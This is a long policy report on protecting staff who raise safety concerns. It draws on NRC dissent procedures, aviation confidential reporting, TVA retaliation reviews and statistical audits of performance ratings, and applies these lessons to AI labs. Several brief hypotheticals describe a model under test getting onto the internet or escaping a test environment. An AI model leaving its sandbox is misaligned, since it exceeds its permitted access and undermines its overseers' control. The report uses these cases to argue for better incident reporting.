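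An NRC spokesman replied that not all objections ended badly. He pointed to the head of the risk analysis division, who had objected to a staff paper in January 2014 and still had his job in June. That a senior manager kept his job for five months is little reassurance to a junior engineer. Another official wrote in *Improving NRC's Internal Processes* (2014), a statement carried by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, that most employees knew about the process and would be willing to use it. The official acknowledged that some users felt they had faced negative consequences, and said the agency had revised the procedure.

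The NRC's enforcement office later studied reprisals for dissent, and the agency released the study with redactions in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The office surveyed people whose cases had closed by the end of 2013, then those whose cases closed between 2014 and 2016. Many believed they had suffered for objecting. Among people who had filed non-concurrences, a smaller share in the second survey thought their appraisals had suffered, but response rates had also fallen. The agency blacked out the percentages and response rates, saying that so few people had used the procedures that the numbers could identify them.

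Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained an uncensored page about the DPO users. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) calculated from the percentages that about nine people had answered the first survey. Every answer in the second was either 0% or 100%, so only one person may have responded. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* quotes the finding that "every single respondent" felt they had suffered, which sounds far more damning to readers who don't know it may describe one person.

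These surveys can't establish how often managers punished objectors. The most useful finding in the 2018 study is that, although the rule on appraisals was already in place, it was "not clear how offices ensure compliance". The study also found no single place where the agency collected complaints of reprisal, and could identify perhaps five in three years. The agency has since filled one gap, as the 2023 procedure refers to a separate policy for handling allegations of retaliation. That policy still depends on an employee making a complaint, and the 2018 study suggested that some employees were afraid to make one.

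Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable, with response rates of nearly 80%, according to Lochbaum. The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. In 2015, about a third believed that using the two formal procedures harmed a career, and about half didn't know whether it did. That year, about 62% said they would be willing to use the procedures and around 15% said they would not. Of those who were unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences.

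### The standard the NRC applies to nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the plants it regulates partly by whether their workers are afraid to raise concerns. It defines a chilling effect as a perception that managers are suppressing or discouraging concerns, or will punish people who raise them. If this affects more than an isolated individual, the NRC calls it a "chilled work environment". The agency doesn't have to prove retaliation to reach that finding.

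When 20% or more of a plant's employees say they fear retaliation, the NRC has historically treated this as a possible reason for the plant's management to act. The threshold is a rough guide, and the agency also considers other evidence. The NRC can send the company a "chilling effect letter" to make sure it deals with the problem. It sent one to the nuclear company Holtec in 2026 after an inspection found a chilled work environment, according to an NRC (2026) announcement.

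The NRC came close to failing its own test for a chilled work environment. In 2016, 20% of its employees who answered a federal survey said they could not raise concerns without fear of negative consequences, and 17% said so in 2017. Lochbaum argues that the agency tolerates in its own offices what it would not accept at a plant. The enforcement office wrote that the data did not conclusively show a chilled work environment but left "room for improvement". Lochbaum has the stronger argument under the agency's own definition, which depends on perception. But the survey question covered "negative consequences", which is broader than retaliation, so the figures are not exactly comparable to the threshold for plants.

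Some plants go further than the NRC does for its own staff. In 2004 the owners of the Salem and Hope Creek plants told the agency that they had set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary actions, promotions and transfers. The board checked that managers were not punishing workers for raising safety concerns. Such a board can stop a retaliatory decision before it takes effect, without waiting for a complaint. It might still miss a slightly low rating that leads to no immediate action.

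### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without resigning or leaking. A diplomat sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, and receives a written reply. The department's rules forbid reprisals and restrict who may learn the diplomat's name.

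That spring, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, backed a cable in which his staff condemned their government's silence about killings by Pakistan's army. The Nixon administration removed him from his post. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union and professional body, gave him an award for dissent the same year. It still gives awards for constructive dissent to diplomats at different career stages. The awards show that colleagues respect an objector, but the association doesn't write diplomats' evaluations.

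A diplomat's supervisor writes an evaluation, and the supervisor's own boss reviews it. Selection boards then compare diplomats' files and rank the diplomats for promotion. Like Google's old promotion committees, the boards judge people from a written file, but the supervisor's evaluation is a large part of a diplomat's file.

Earlier promotion criteria included openness to dissent as a leadership skill. Under them, diplomats were expected to disagree inside the department and support its decisions in public. In 2025 the department dropped a criterion on diversity and inclusion and added one called fidelity, which covers how faithfully diplomats carry out the government's policy.

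Fidelity need not conflict with dissent. Diplomats have always had to carry out policies they dislike, and NRC employees must also carry out decisions they opposed. A diplomat who sends a dissent message and then defends the official position abroad has arguably still shown fidelity. But a supervisor who sees dissent as disloyalty, as people in Burris's experiments did, could now record that judgement under an official heading.

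Outsiders would struggle to detect this. The Dissenter notes that the NRC, unlike the State Department, publishes how often employees use its channel, what they object to and how the agency resolves each case. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has urged agencies to publish such data, including whether users report retaliation. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* also recommends allowing appeals and anonymous dissent, and bases many of its recommendations on NRC practice.

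### What a company could copy

The NRC's experience suggests that a formal right to dissent can survive when supervisors still write the evaluations, but mainly as a way for employees to make the agency respond. The record can also matter later. In September 2026, for example, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, with management's responses. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gave the agency 15 days. The right is much less certain to protect employees from a quietly lowered rating, because they may be unable to prove why it was lowered and the agency has had no clear way to check.

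An AI company could adopt much of the procedure without a change in the law. It could let an objector nominate a panel member, require a written decision and allow an appeal to someone outside the product team. It could also copy the appraisal rule and have executives review proposed dismissals and demotions, as the owners of Salem and Hope Creek did. The timetable would need to be far shorter, because an engineer who wants three more weeks for a hacking test can't wait 27 weeks for a decision. If the panel reports after the release, its findings can only help with later releases.

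Other protections come from working for the government. An NRC employee who suspects retaliation can go to the inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that investigates reprisals against federal workers. Unionised staff can also file a grievance under their contract, which bans retaliation for using the dissent procedures. Lochbaum could use freedom of information law to obtain the reprisal study. At a private AI company, the people who investigate a complaint usually work for the same chief executive as the manager who wrote the rating, and the public has no right to the file.

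The plants' review boards are easier to copy because private companies already use them, but those companies answer to a regulator that can ask whether workers are afraid to raise concerns. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to run a reporting channel, but it doesn't assign any agency to survey their staff or send the developers chilling effect letters.

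## Aviation: keeping reports away from the people who judge the reporter

At the NRC, supervisors usually know which employee filed an objection, and a rule forbids them to hold it against that person. US aviation relies more on secrecy. Pilots, mechanics and other staff send NASA more than 100,000 safety reports a year, and NASA removes their names before the aviation regulator sees anything. After Denmark promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment in 2001, it received many more reports, although it changed several other things at the same time. An AI company could use the same method for engineers who report their own mistakes. It would help much less when an engineer wants to delay a launch, particularly in a small team.

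### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

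The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

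1. The reporter describes the problem on a form and puts their name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days.
3. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert without names to an organisation that is able to fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
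5. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter as a dated receipt and removes all other identifying details.
6. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

Some of the alerts lead to small fixes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. NASA cannot order such fixes, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that the reports are unverified.

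### What immunity a reporter gets

The receipt can save a pilot from a penalty. If the FAA learns from another source that the pilot broke a rule, it may still record a violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an aircraft accident or a lack of competence.
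- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

The secrecy also has exceptions. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names attached. In other cases, the FAA promises not to ask for anyone's identity. It wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

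The immunity covers penalties from the FAA, but it doesn't stop an airline from giving a pilot a poor rating if the airline learns of the mistake some other way. ASRS therefore protects a career mainly by not telling the employer who reported. But some organisations forward copies of reports from their own internal systems to NASA, so the employer has those reports first.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. AIN (2025) reported an average of 11,000 a month for 2025, or about 132,000 a year. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

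### Denmark loses confidentiality, then restores it

In 1997 Denmark's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of safety reports under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association went on national television and described the obstacles to reporting. Parliament unanimously changed the law the next year.

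Under the new system, which began in August 2001, aviation staff had to report safety problems, but the authorities could not disclose the reports and prosecutors could not use them against the people who filed them. Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) adds that controllers who reported within 72 hours were also protected from discipline. The protection did not apply to accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. Immunity from discipline comes closer than the American waiver to protecting a reporter's performance review, though a manager could still give a low rating without calling it discipline.

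Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the change for flight operations, and the Global Aviation Information Network gives the figures for air traffic control:

| Type of report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flight operations | – | Up more than 75% |
| Air traffic control, all reports | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year |
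| Aircraft that came too close together | 15 in a year | 40 to 50 in the first year |

The regulator received 3,617 reports of all types in 2002, and the average later settled at about 3,700 a year.

The jump from 15 to 980 reports is striking but misleading. All 15 earlier reports seem to have been about aircraft that came too close together, and reports of that kind roughly tripled. Most of the other 900 or so probably described events that controllers had not previously had to report.

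Confidentiality was also only one of several changes. Reporting became compulsory, and failing to report became an offence. The air traffic control company briefed its controllers extensively, let them report from any computer, and set up a department with six investigators who told reporters what they found. Any of these changes could have increased reporting even if controllers were no less afraid.

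Reports to the regulator were also low before the reform. For example, if it received 100 reports from pilots in 1996 and 50 a year from 1998 until the reform, a 75% rise would bring that to about 88, still below the 1996 level. The true rise was somewhat larger than 75%, but much of it may have been a recovery from the disclosures of 1997.

Those disclosures are better evidence that confidentiality matters than the reform is, because Christensen mentions no other change in the rules at the time. A Dutch case suggests that staff can fear exposure even when nobody is punished. Prosecutors took three controllers to court over a near-collision at Schiphol airport in 1998, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon wrote for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had warned that such prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture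 with few reports.

### Why a better team can record more errors

A rise in reports, such as the one at Boeing, can mean that more has gone wrong or that people are more willing to report problems. A fall is just as hard to interpret. According to AIN, when reports to a scheme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved but cautioned that employees might have taken part less.

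Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found this problem by accident. She expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units chosen at random from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about how their unit worked.

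The units with better-rated managers had more recorded errors. The error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and correlated at 0.74 with ratings of how well the nurse manager coached staff. Edmondson attributed this to staff in these units being more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

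Comparing errors by how the investigators learned of them also supports this explanation. For errors known only because someone reported them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that the investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If good managers had caused more errors, the charts should have shown it too. With only eight units, though, some of the gap between the correlations could be chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected.

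Later research gives her explanation some support, but it doesn't show that good units usually have worse records. In *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, a survey of 924 nurses at one hospital, nurses who felt safe and had inclusive managers reported more errors. But *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a review, found that four of six studies linked better safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. A good manager may both prevent errors and get more of the remaining ones reported, so the recorded number could rise or fall.

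Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that the effect is a property of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not of a whole organisation. An AI company could therefore have one team that reports everything and another that reports almost nothing, and its executives might well think the second team was safer.

### Bonuses for having few injuries

In 2010 about 22% of US manufacturers gave workers prizes or bonuses for low rates of recorded injuries, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others in 2005, had such bonuses. An independent panel later found that workers there had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The low injury rates that the bonuses rewarded were clearly no guarantee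 against a disaster, but this evidence doesn't show that the bonuses silenced anyone.

Several experts GAO interviewed thought these bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries, especially when the injury is easy to hide and the reward is large. They expected the effect to be stronger when a whole team loses its reward over one injury, because colleagues then press the injured person to keep quiet. In a survey of 135 construction workers, 27% had failed to report an injury, and their reasons included the loss of incentive prizes, according to Safety+Health's *What keeps construction workers from reporting injuries?* (2013).

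The statistical evidence is weaker than the experts' confidence suggests. GAO found only two studies that had tested whether rewards affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on what workers remembered or believed about reporting. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices and also found no link between rewards and reporting. But workers reported injuries 50% less often where employers disciplined people for getting hurt, according to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*. So the evidence that punishment suppresses injury reports is stronger than the evidence that rewards do.

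Injuries can also go unrecorded after a worker reports them. In a survey for GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), more than a third of health practitioners said that employers or workers had pressured them to undertreat an injury so that the employer would not have to record it.

Underreporting can reverse a comparison between employers. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research by Probst and colleagues, who found that 81% of injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate and 47% at those with a good one. If two such employers each had 100 injuries, the worse one would record 19 and the better one 53, so a bonus for the lowest count would go to the worse employer.

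An AI company that rewarded teams for having few safety incidents would run the same risk. Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet for two minutes and does no damage, and only two engineers notice. If one report would cost the whole team its bonus, both have a reason to say nothing. Even if they speak up, the team could record the event as expected behaviour, much as an employer might record a serious cut as first aid. The case would have both of the experts' warning signs, a large reward and an incident that is easy to hide.

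The company could instead reward people for pointing out hazards. According to GAO, the US workplace safety agency OSHA favours this approach, and since 2013 it has barred rewards based on injury rates in all its cooperative programmes, which exempt employers with good safety systems from routine inspections. But one of the two studies GAO identified tested rewards for safe behaviour, and it found no effect on reporting either. The main argument for such rewards is that they give nobody a reason to hide an incident.

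### Would a system like NASA's help an AI engineer?

A reporting system like aviation's would help most in cases like a pilot's. An engineer who set up a test environment badly and let a model out of it is much like a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude. The event has happened, other people need to know about it, and the engineer fears blame. A promise of immunity for prompt reports of honest mistakes gives that engineer a reason to come forward.

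The engineer who argued in November for finishing the hacking test had not made a mistake, so immunity for mistakes would not have helped them. They disagreed with colleagues about a risk that might never materialise. A reporting system can still cover such risks. NASA accepts reports of "actual or potential" deficiencies, so a pilot can warn of a confusing procedure before anyone has crashed. But an airport can check a confusing sign without knowing who complained about it, whereas deciding whether a model is safe enough to release depends on arguments. Someone has to answer questions and objections while the decision can still change, and an engineer who does that in a launch meeting can't remain anonymous.

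Staying anonymous is hard on a small team, which is also a problem for OpenAI's anonymous line. Thousands of airline pilots write to NASA each month, so a report is difficult to trace once the flight details are removed. At an AI lab, perhaps only five people know that a particular hacking test is unfinished. Their manager might try to guess who reported it, and the wrong person could suffer.

Removing more detail doesn't solve this, because without the model's name, the kind of test and the date, the report would contain only the claim that a company plans to release a model before finishing a test, and nobody could act on that. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, Britain's aviation regulator accepts confidential reports but warns people who file them that confidentiality may hinder an investigation.

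A single outside body that took reports from every AI company could more easily keep each reporter anonymous, because there would be more possible reporters. It could also notice, for instance, that engineers at four companies had all seen models escape through the same flaw in a testing tool, the kind of warning TWA's pilots never received. But it could not disguise a dispute about one launch, because everyone involved would recognise it.

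Such a body would also need permission to receive the reports. Unlike a report about a badly painted taxiway, a report about an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets, such as what the model can do, how the company trained it or how to break its safeguards. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though the company had asked METR to investigate. Engineers at other companies could not safely assume they were allowed to report to an outside organisation just because it was respected. In aviation, the FAA and NASA settled this in advance with a written agreement, and a federal regulation prevents the FAA from using the reports to punish people. AI companies would need a similar agreement on who may receive a report, which details it may contain and how the recipient must protect them.

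California's SB 53 lets some employees report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, both of which are enforcers, as the FAA was in 1975. An engineer who only objected to a launch has little to fear from them, but a colleague whose error caused the danger may be less willing to help document it if the report could reach a prosecutor.

An AI company could copy NASA's returned strip without involving an outside body. An engineer would file a warning with an office that issues a dated receipt and keeps no record of the engineer's name. If the next performance review said the engineer had raised problems too late, they could use the receipt to show when they gave the warning. This would mean giving up their anonymity, but they could see the rating before deciding.

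## How to design and audit a review system that protects dissent

An AI company could protect objectors by judging objections on their reasoning, allowing for the delays they cause, and having someone outside the team check any lowered rating that follows. In the closest precedent for such checks, a nuclear utility agreed in 2009 to check proposed punishments for signs of retaliation, but often failed to do so. A large company could catch that kind of failure by statistically comparing the ratings of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues, but the results won't be very informative until dozens of people have raised concerns.

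### Credit for the reasoning, whatever the result

Accurate warnings about rare events usually look mistaken afterwards, so a company that credits only the warnings that prove right will discourage good ones. It could avoid this by grading each objection when the employee makes it. Two people outside the team would spend an hour on four questions:

- Does the objection name a specific harm?
- Does it use the evidence available at the time?
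- Does it identify a result that would settle the matter?
- Does it estimate the cost of waiting?

Reviewers would grade each objection and file the grade before anyone knew the outcome. If an engineer argued for finishing a hacking test and earned a good grade for it in November, a clean test result in December could not lower that grade. At two hours each, grading 40 objections a year would take 80 hours of staff time.

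The evidence for this is indirect, because the quality that Brykman and Raver linked to better evaluations included novelty and feasibility as well as sound reasoning. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms* (2023) mentions "speak up" awards among remedies others have proposed. An award is cheaper than a grading system but reaches only a few people, and a company may be tempted to choose people whose warnings came true.

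A good grade won't help the objector much if the whole team still misses its target, so the company also needs to adjust the target when a documented concern delays the launch. Suppose a team is already two weeks late when an executive pauses its launch for three weeks to finish a safety test. The company would extend the team's deadline by three weeks and still hold the team responsible for the original two-week delay.

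The drawback is that a late team gains a reason to look for a concern. The company can limit this by recording the expected launch date before the pause and excusing only the days on which a named person ordered the team to wait. No one seems to have directly tested whether excusing these delays makes people more willing to object, though the ethics staff who described launch targets as their main obstacle would probably expect it to.

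### A second reader for lowered ratings

If an employee's rating drops within 12 months after they raise a concern, someone outside the team should read the evidence before the rating becomes final. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, has tried something similar for disciplinary decisions at its nuclear plants.

Two cases at TVA's Browns Ferry plant led to the review. Investigators from the NRC, the nuclear regulator, found that a contractor had lost a job there partly for criticising the quality assurance programme, and that a mechanic had lost temporary duties as a foreman after raising concerns about fitness-for-duty testing. According to a report by TVA's inspector general, *TVA Nuclear's Process for Addressing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 Confirmatory Order* (Kulisek and Jacosalem, 2018), TVA agreed in a 2009 settlement to review proposed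 punishments before they took effect.

TVA's *Adverse Employment Action* (2011) sets out the procedure for its own employees:

1. The manager fills in a form about the proposed action and whether the employee has raised a concern that the law protects.
2. A personnel specialist independently checks whether the employee has filed problem reports or used the employee concerns programme.
3. If the employee has raised a concern, a vice president or a delegate reviews the case, and may object, ask questions or let it go ahead.
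4. If the action could look like retaliation or silence other people, the manager must propose an alternative or write a plan to limit the chilling effect.

TVA aimed to finish the review within five working days of the specialist's screening, so the procedure need not delay a decision for long.

The review covered discipline, compulsory job cuts, forced permanent transfers and loss of access to a site. TVA's general definition of an adverse action was broad enough to include pay, but its list of actions that needed a review did not include performance ratings, so a manager could apparently have given a worker a low rating without a vice president reviewing it. The specialist's check also depended on written records, so it could miss someone who had objected only in a meeting.

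TVA often did not follow its own procedure. In 2014 it concluded that it had not applied the review effectively or consistently since March 2010, although NRC inspectors had approved it in December 2012. In 2016 TVA's auditors randomly sampled 85 adverse actions and identified 20 that might have needed a plan to limit the chilling effect. Managers had not completed a plan for any of them. A later audit that year found that Browns Ferry was following the procedure, a second plant had lapses, and a third, Watts Bar, was still failing to follow it. NRC (2017) announced that Watts Bar had not properly implemented the review from November 2014 to August 2016 and that TVA had agreed to a long list of corrective actions.

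Kulisek and Jacosalem blamed the failures on TVA's approach, which made nobody accountable for keeping the review going. An AI company that copies the idea should therefore make one person accountable for it, and have an auditor read a sample of files each year instead of checking that a procedure exists. TVA's experience provides little evidence about whether a review protects people when managers carry it out properly, because for years many managers didn't.

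An AI company would also have to add ratings, bonuses and stock grants to the list. If 50 employees raised concerns in a year and a fifth of all ratings fell, the reader would have about ten files, which is manageable. The reader could look at the employee's work and write down a provisional rating before reading the manager's explanation. But a rule about lowered ratings misses employees who deserved a higher rating and didn't get it, so the reader should also see refused promotions.

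Companies already have a selfish reason to do some of this. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, tells them to check whether a whistleblower's rating is consistent with those of comparable employees, because the whistleblower is likely to make that comparison in any dispute.

### Separating investigators from raters

At Boeing, the managers who decided ratings and pay could also end up investigating safety reports. An AI company could bar anyone who rates an employee from investigating that employee's concern, and keep the investigators out of the employee's calibration meeting. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2022), a guide from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, recommends that investigators be sufficiently independent of the whistleblower, the accused and other interested parties. It also lists a negative performance assessment as possible retaliation.

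OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report of misconduct to an investigator. But the investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, and OpenAI does not say whether that manager can also rate the employee who made the report. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the company had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still could not tell how independent the compliance team was from lawyers, HR and executives, and found no description of how an employee could appeal.

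Separation complicates the second reader's job because the reader has to know who has raised a concern, and a manager who gets a call from the reader may guess that the employee raised one. The reader could disguise this by also checking other lowered ratings. If the reader checked ten that followed concerns and 20 chosen at random, a manager who got a call and assumed the employee had raised a concern would have only a one-in-three chance of being right. This protection doesn't cover people who report anonymously unless they identify themselves.

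Companies can also leak a reporter's identity by accident. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, at least one former insider says managers automatically learned when an employee took training on how to report wrongdoing. A manager who gets such a notice may start to distrust an employee who hasn't reported anything.

The main drawback of using an independent investigator is the loss of expertise. At a small lab, everyone who understands a dispute about a model may work with the person who raised it. An outside investigator would need time to learn the subject and permission to see confidential material.

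### Why a check after 30 to 45 days comes too early

OpenAI may follow up 30 to 45 days after certain investigations close. This check can catch harassment or a sudden loss of duties, but it can easily miss an annual rating. For example, if a company rates each calendar year's work the following March, the check could take place months before the rating.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | An employee reports that a team is skipping safety tests, and the company delays a launch |
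| 2 March 2026 | The investigation closes |
| 1 to 16 April 2026 | The company asks the employee about retaliation |
| 2 February 2027 | Twelve months have passed since the report |
| 26 March 2027 | The employee's rating for 2026 becomes final |

In April 2026 the employee has just received a rating for 2025, which covers work done before the report. The rating that covers the delayed launch comes more than 11 months after the check. It also comes more than seven weeks after a 12-month protection period would have ended, so the second reader would miss it too. The same gap would affect anyone at this company who raised a concern between 1 January and late March.

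The protection should therefore last for 12 months or until the company has finalised the rating for the period that includes the concern, whichever is later. Bonuses and stock grants may follow later still. A longer period gives the reader more files to review and keeps managers under scrutiny for over a year because of one report, but a shorter one leaves out the decision that most affects the employee's pay.

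The company also shouldn't rely on asking people who have reported concerns how they are. *Monitoring Workplace Retaliation After Investigations*, from the compliance firm Ethisphere, argues that someone who gets a generic email weeks after a report may not trust it or want to revisit the episode. It recommends paying attention to what HR staff already see, including performance reviews, leave records and exit interviews. These records would show a low rating even if the employee didn't complain.

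### An audit with invented numbers

Auditors check whether people who raised concerns got low ratings more often than comparable staff. For example, if 10% of comparable staff get low ratings and raising a concern makes no difference, about 4 of the 40 people who raised concerns during the year should get a low rating.

The actual number will vary by luck. The probability of exactly k low ratings is

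C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 40. Adding up the results for every k from 8 to 40 gives 0.042. Eight or more low ratings would therefore occur by chance about 4% of the time, and an auditor who treated eight as an alarm would wrongly accuse a fair company about once in 24 years.

The audit can miss real retaliation. If raising a concern doubled the risk of a low rating to 20%, the auditor would count eight or more low ratings in only about 56% of years. In the other 44%, the company would pass even though its managers were punishing people for raising concerns.

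Smaller numbers make this much worse, and larger ones help a lot:

| People who raised concerns | Expected low ratings | Alarm at | False alarms at a fair company | Chance of detecting a doubled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 or more | 26% | 62% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 or more | 1% | 12% |
| 40 | 4 | 8 or more | 4% | 56% |
| 120 | 12 | 19 or more | 3% | 90% |

Two low ratings among ten people are weak evidence of a problem, since chance alone produces two or more about 26% of the time. Requiring at least four low ratings to trigger an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but the audit then misses a doubled risk of low ratings almost nine times out of ten.

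A company with 40 concerns a year could reach 120 by pooling three years, but by then some of the people it had punished would have left. Three labs could get an answer sooner by pooling a single year, but the total might not reveal one bad lab. If one lab doubled the risk and the other two were fair, the combined count would reach 19 only about a quarter of the time. The auditor should therefore look at each lab's figures as well as the total.

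These calculations treat the ratings as independent, but one harsh manager may rate several of the 40, or the same person may raise concerns in all three years. Either would make high counts more common at a company that doesn't punish dissent, so a careful auditor would somewhat raise the count that triggers an alarm.

### Comparing people with similar records

The 10% figure is fair only if the people who raised concerns would otherwise have had typical ratings. Suppose that 10 of the 40 had a low rating the year before, and that such people have a 30% chance of another one, against 8% for everyone else. The expected number of low ratings is then

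10 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.08 = 5.4

Eight or more would now occur by chance about 15% of the time instead of 4%, so a result that looked like a warning sign would be fairly ordinary.

The auditor should use ratings from before each person's *first* known objection. Attaullah Baig says that Meta marked him down for years before he complained to a regulator. If that is true, an auditor who started from his rating just before the complaint would mistake earlier punishment for weak performance. Some employees will have no rating from before their first objection, particularly at a young company.

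Matching people by job, seniority and manager would also help, since some managers give more low ratings than others. But a team at an AI lab may have only one person who tests models for hacking ability, which leaves no close match. Calibration records can help show where low ratings come from. If managers propose normal ratings for objectors and calibration lowers them, the company needs to change what happens in the meeting. If the managers proposed the low ratings themselves, it should look at the managers.

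### Publishing the results without exposing people

An outside auditor could do all this without telling either side who the objectors are. The compliance office would send the auditor a list of people who had raised concerns. The personnel department would send ratings for every employee, so it could not learn which employees the auditor was checking. The auditor would match the two lists, run the calculation and delete the names.

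Small numbers can still identify people, which is why the NRC blacked out the percentages in its study of reprisals. Transparency International, in guidance on monitoring internal reporting systems, suggests publishing ranges such as "zero", "1-3" or "four and above".

Reporting the number of low ratings as a range protects identities but can make an audit meaningless to outsiders. Among 40 people, "four and above" covers both 4 low ratings, which would be expected at a fair company, and 12, which would be alarming. The auditor could instead set an alarm level in advance and publish only the number of people covered and whether the number of low ratings reached that level. A minimum group size of, say, 30 would make it hard to work out anything about one person.

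Published proposals for AI companies don't go this far. AIWI wants them to disclose retaliation complaints, the share of people who left after making a report, how satisfied those people were, and how often they appealed. It also recommends regular outside audits and offers free help finding an auditor. Of the six companies it tracks (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral), it lists none that publishes outcomes. Publishing some figures is common elsewhere; AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

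Transparency International also wants organisations to report how many retaliation complaints they upheld and what kind of harm they found. Those figures depend on people complaining, so the main advantage of comparing ratings is that it includes employees who never suspected retaliation.

A lab might resist an audit because an employee's lawyers could demand the results in a lawsuit, or it might try to keep the audit secret by running it through its own lawyers. AIWI points out that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim legal privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. An audit that only the company's lawyers can read might still improve ratings, but it gives engineers no reason to trust those ratings when they are deciding whether to speak up.

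### Weak performers who file for protection

An employee who expects a low rating might raise a concern to make the rating harder to give. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested whistleblower protection in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Whistleblower Protection*. Protection led people to report more misbehaviour, but claims without merit gave the participants who acted as prosecutors less reason to investigate, which undermined some of the deterrence that protection was supposed to create. Likewise, a compliance team at an AI company that had read too many weak warnings might skim a well-founded one.

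Abusive reports currently seem rare. In a 2021 survey of European companies cited by Transparency International, 78% said that fewer than 2% of the reports they received were abusive. But the companies decided for themselves what counted as abusive, and employees may have had little to gain from abusing the reporting channels. Guaranteeing a second look at a low rating would give them more reason to do so.

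The second reader reduces that reward by checking the evidence rather than blocking the rating. If an employee missed six deadlines before raising a concern, those deadlines would still count as evidence. The company could also require each concern to include something checkable, such as the name of the unfinished test. That would stop some empty claims, but it would also discourage people who have a sound suspicion and no access to the proof.

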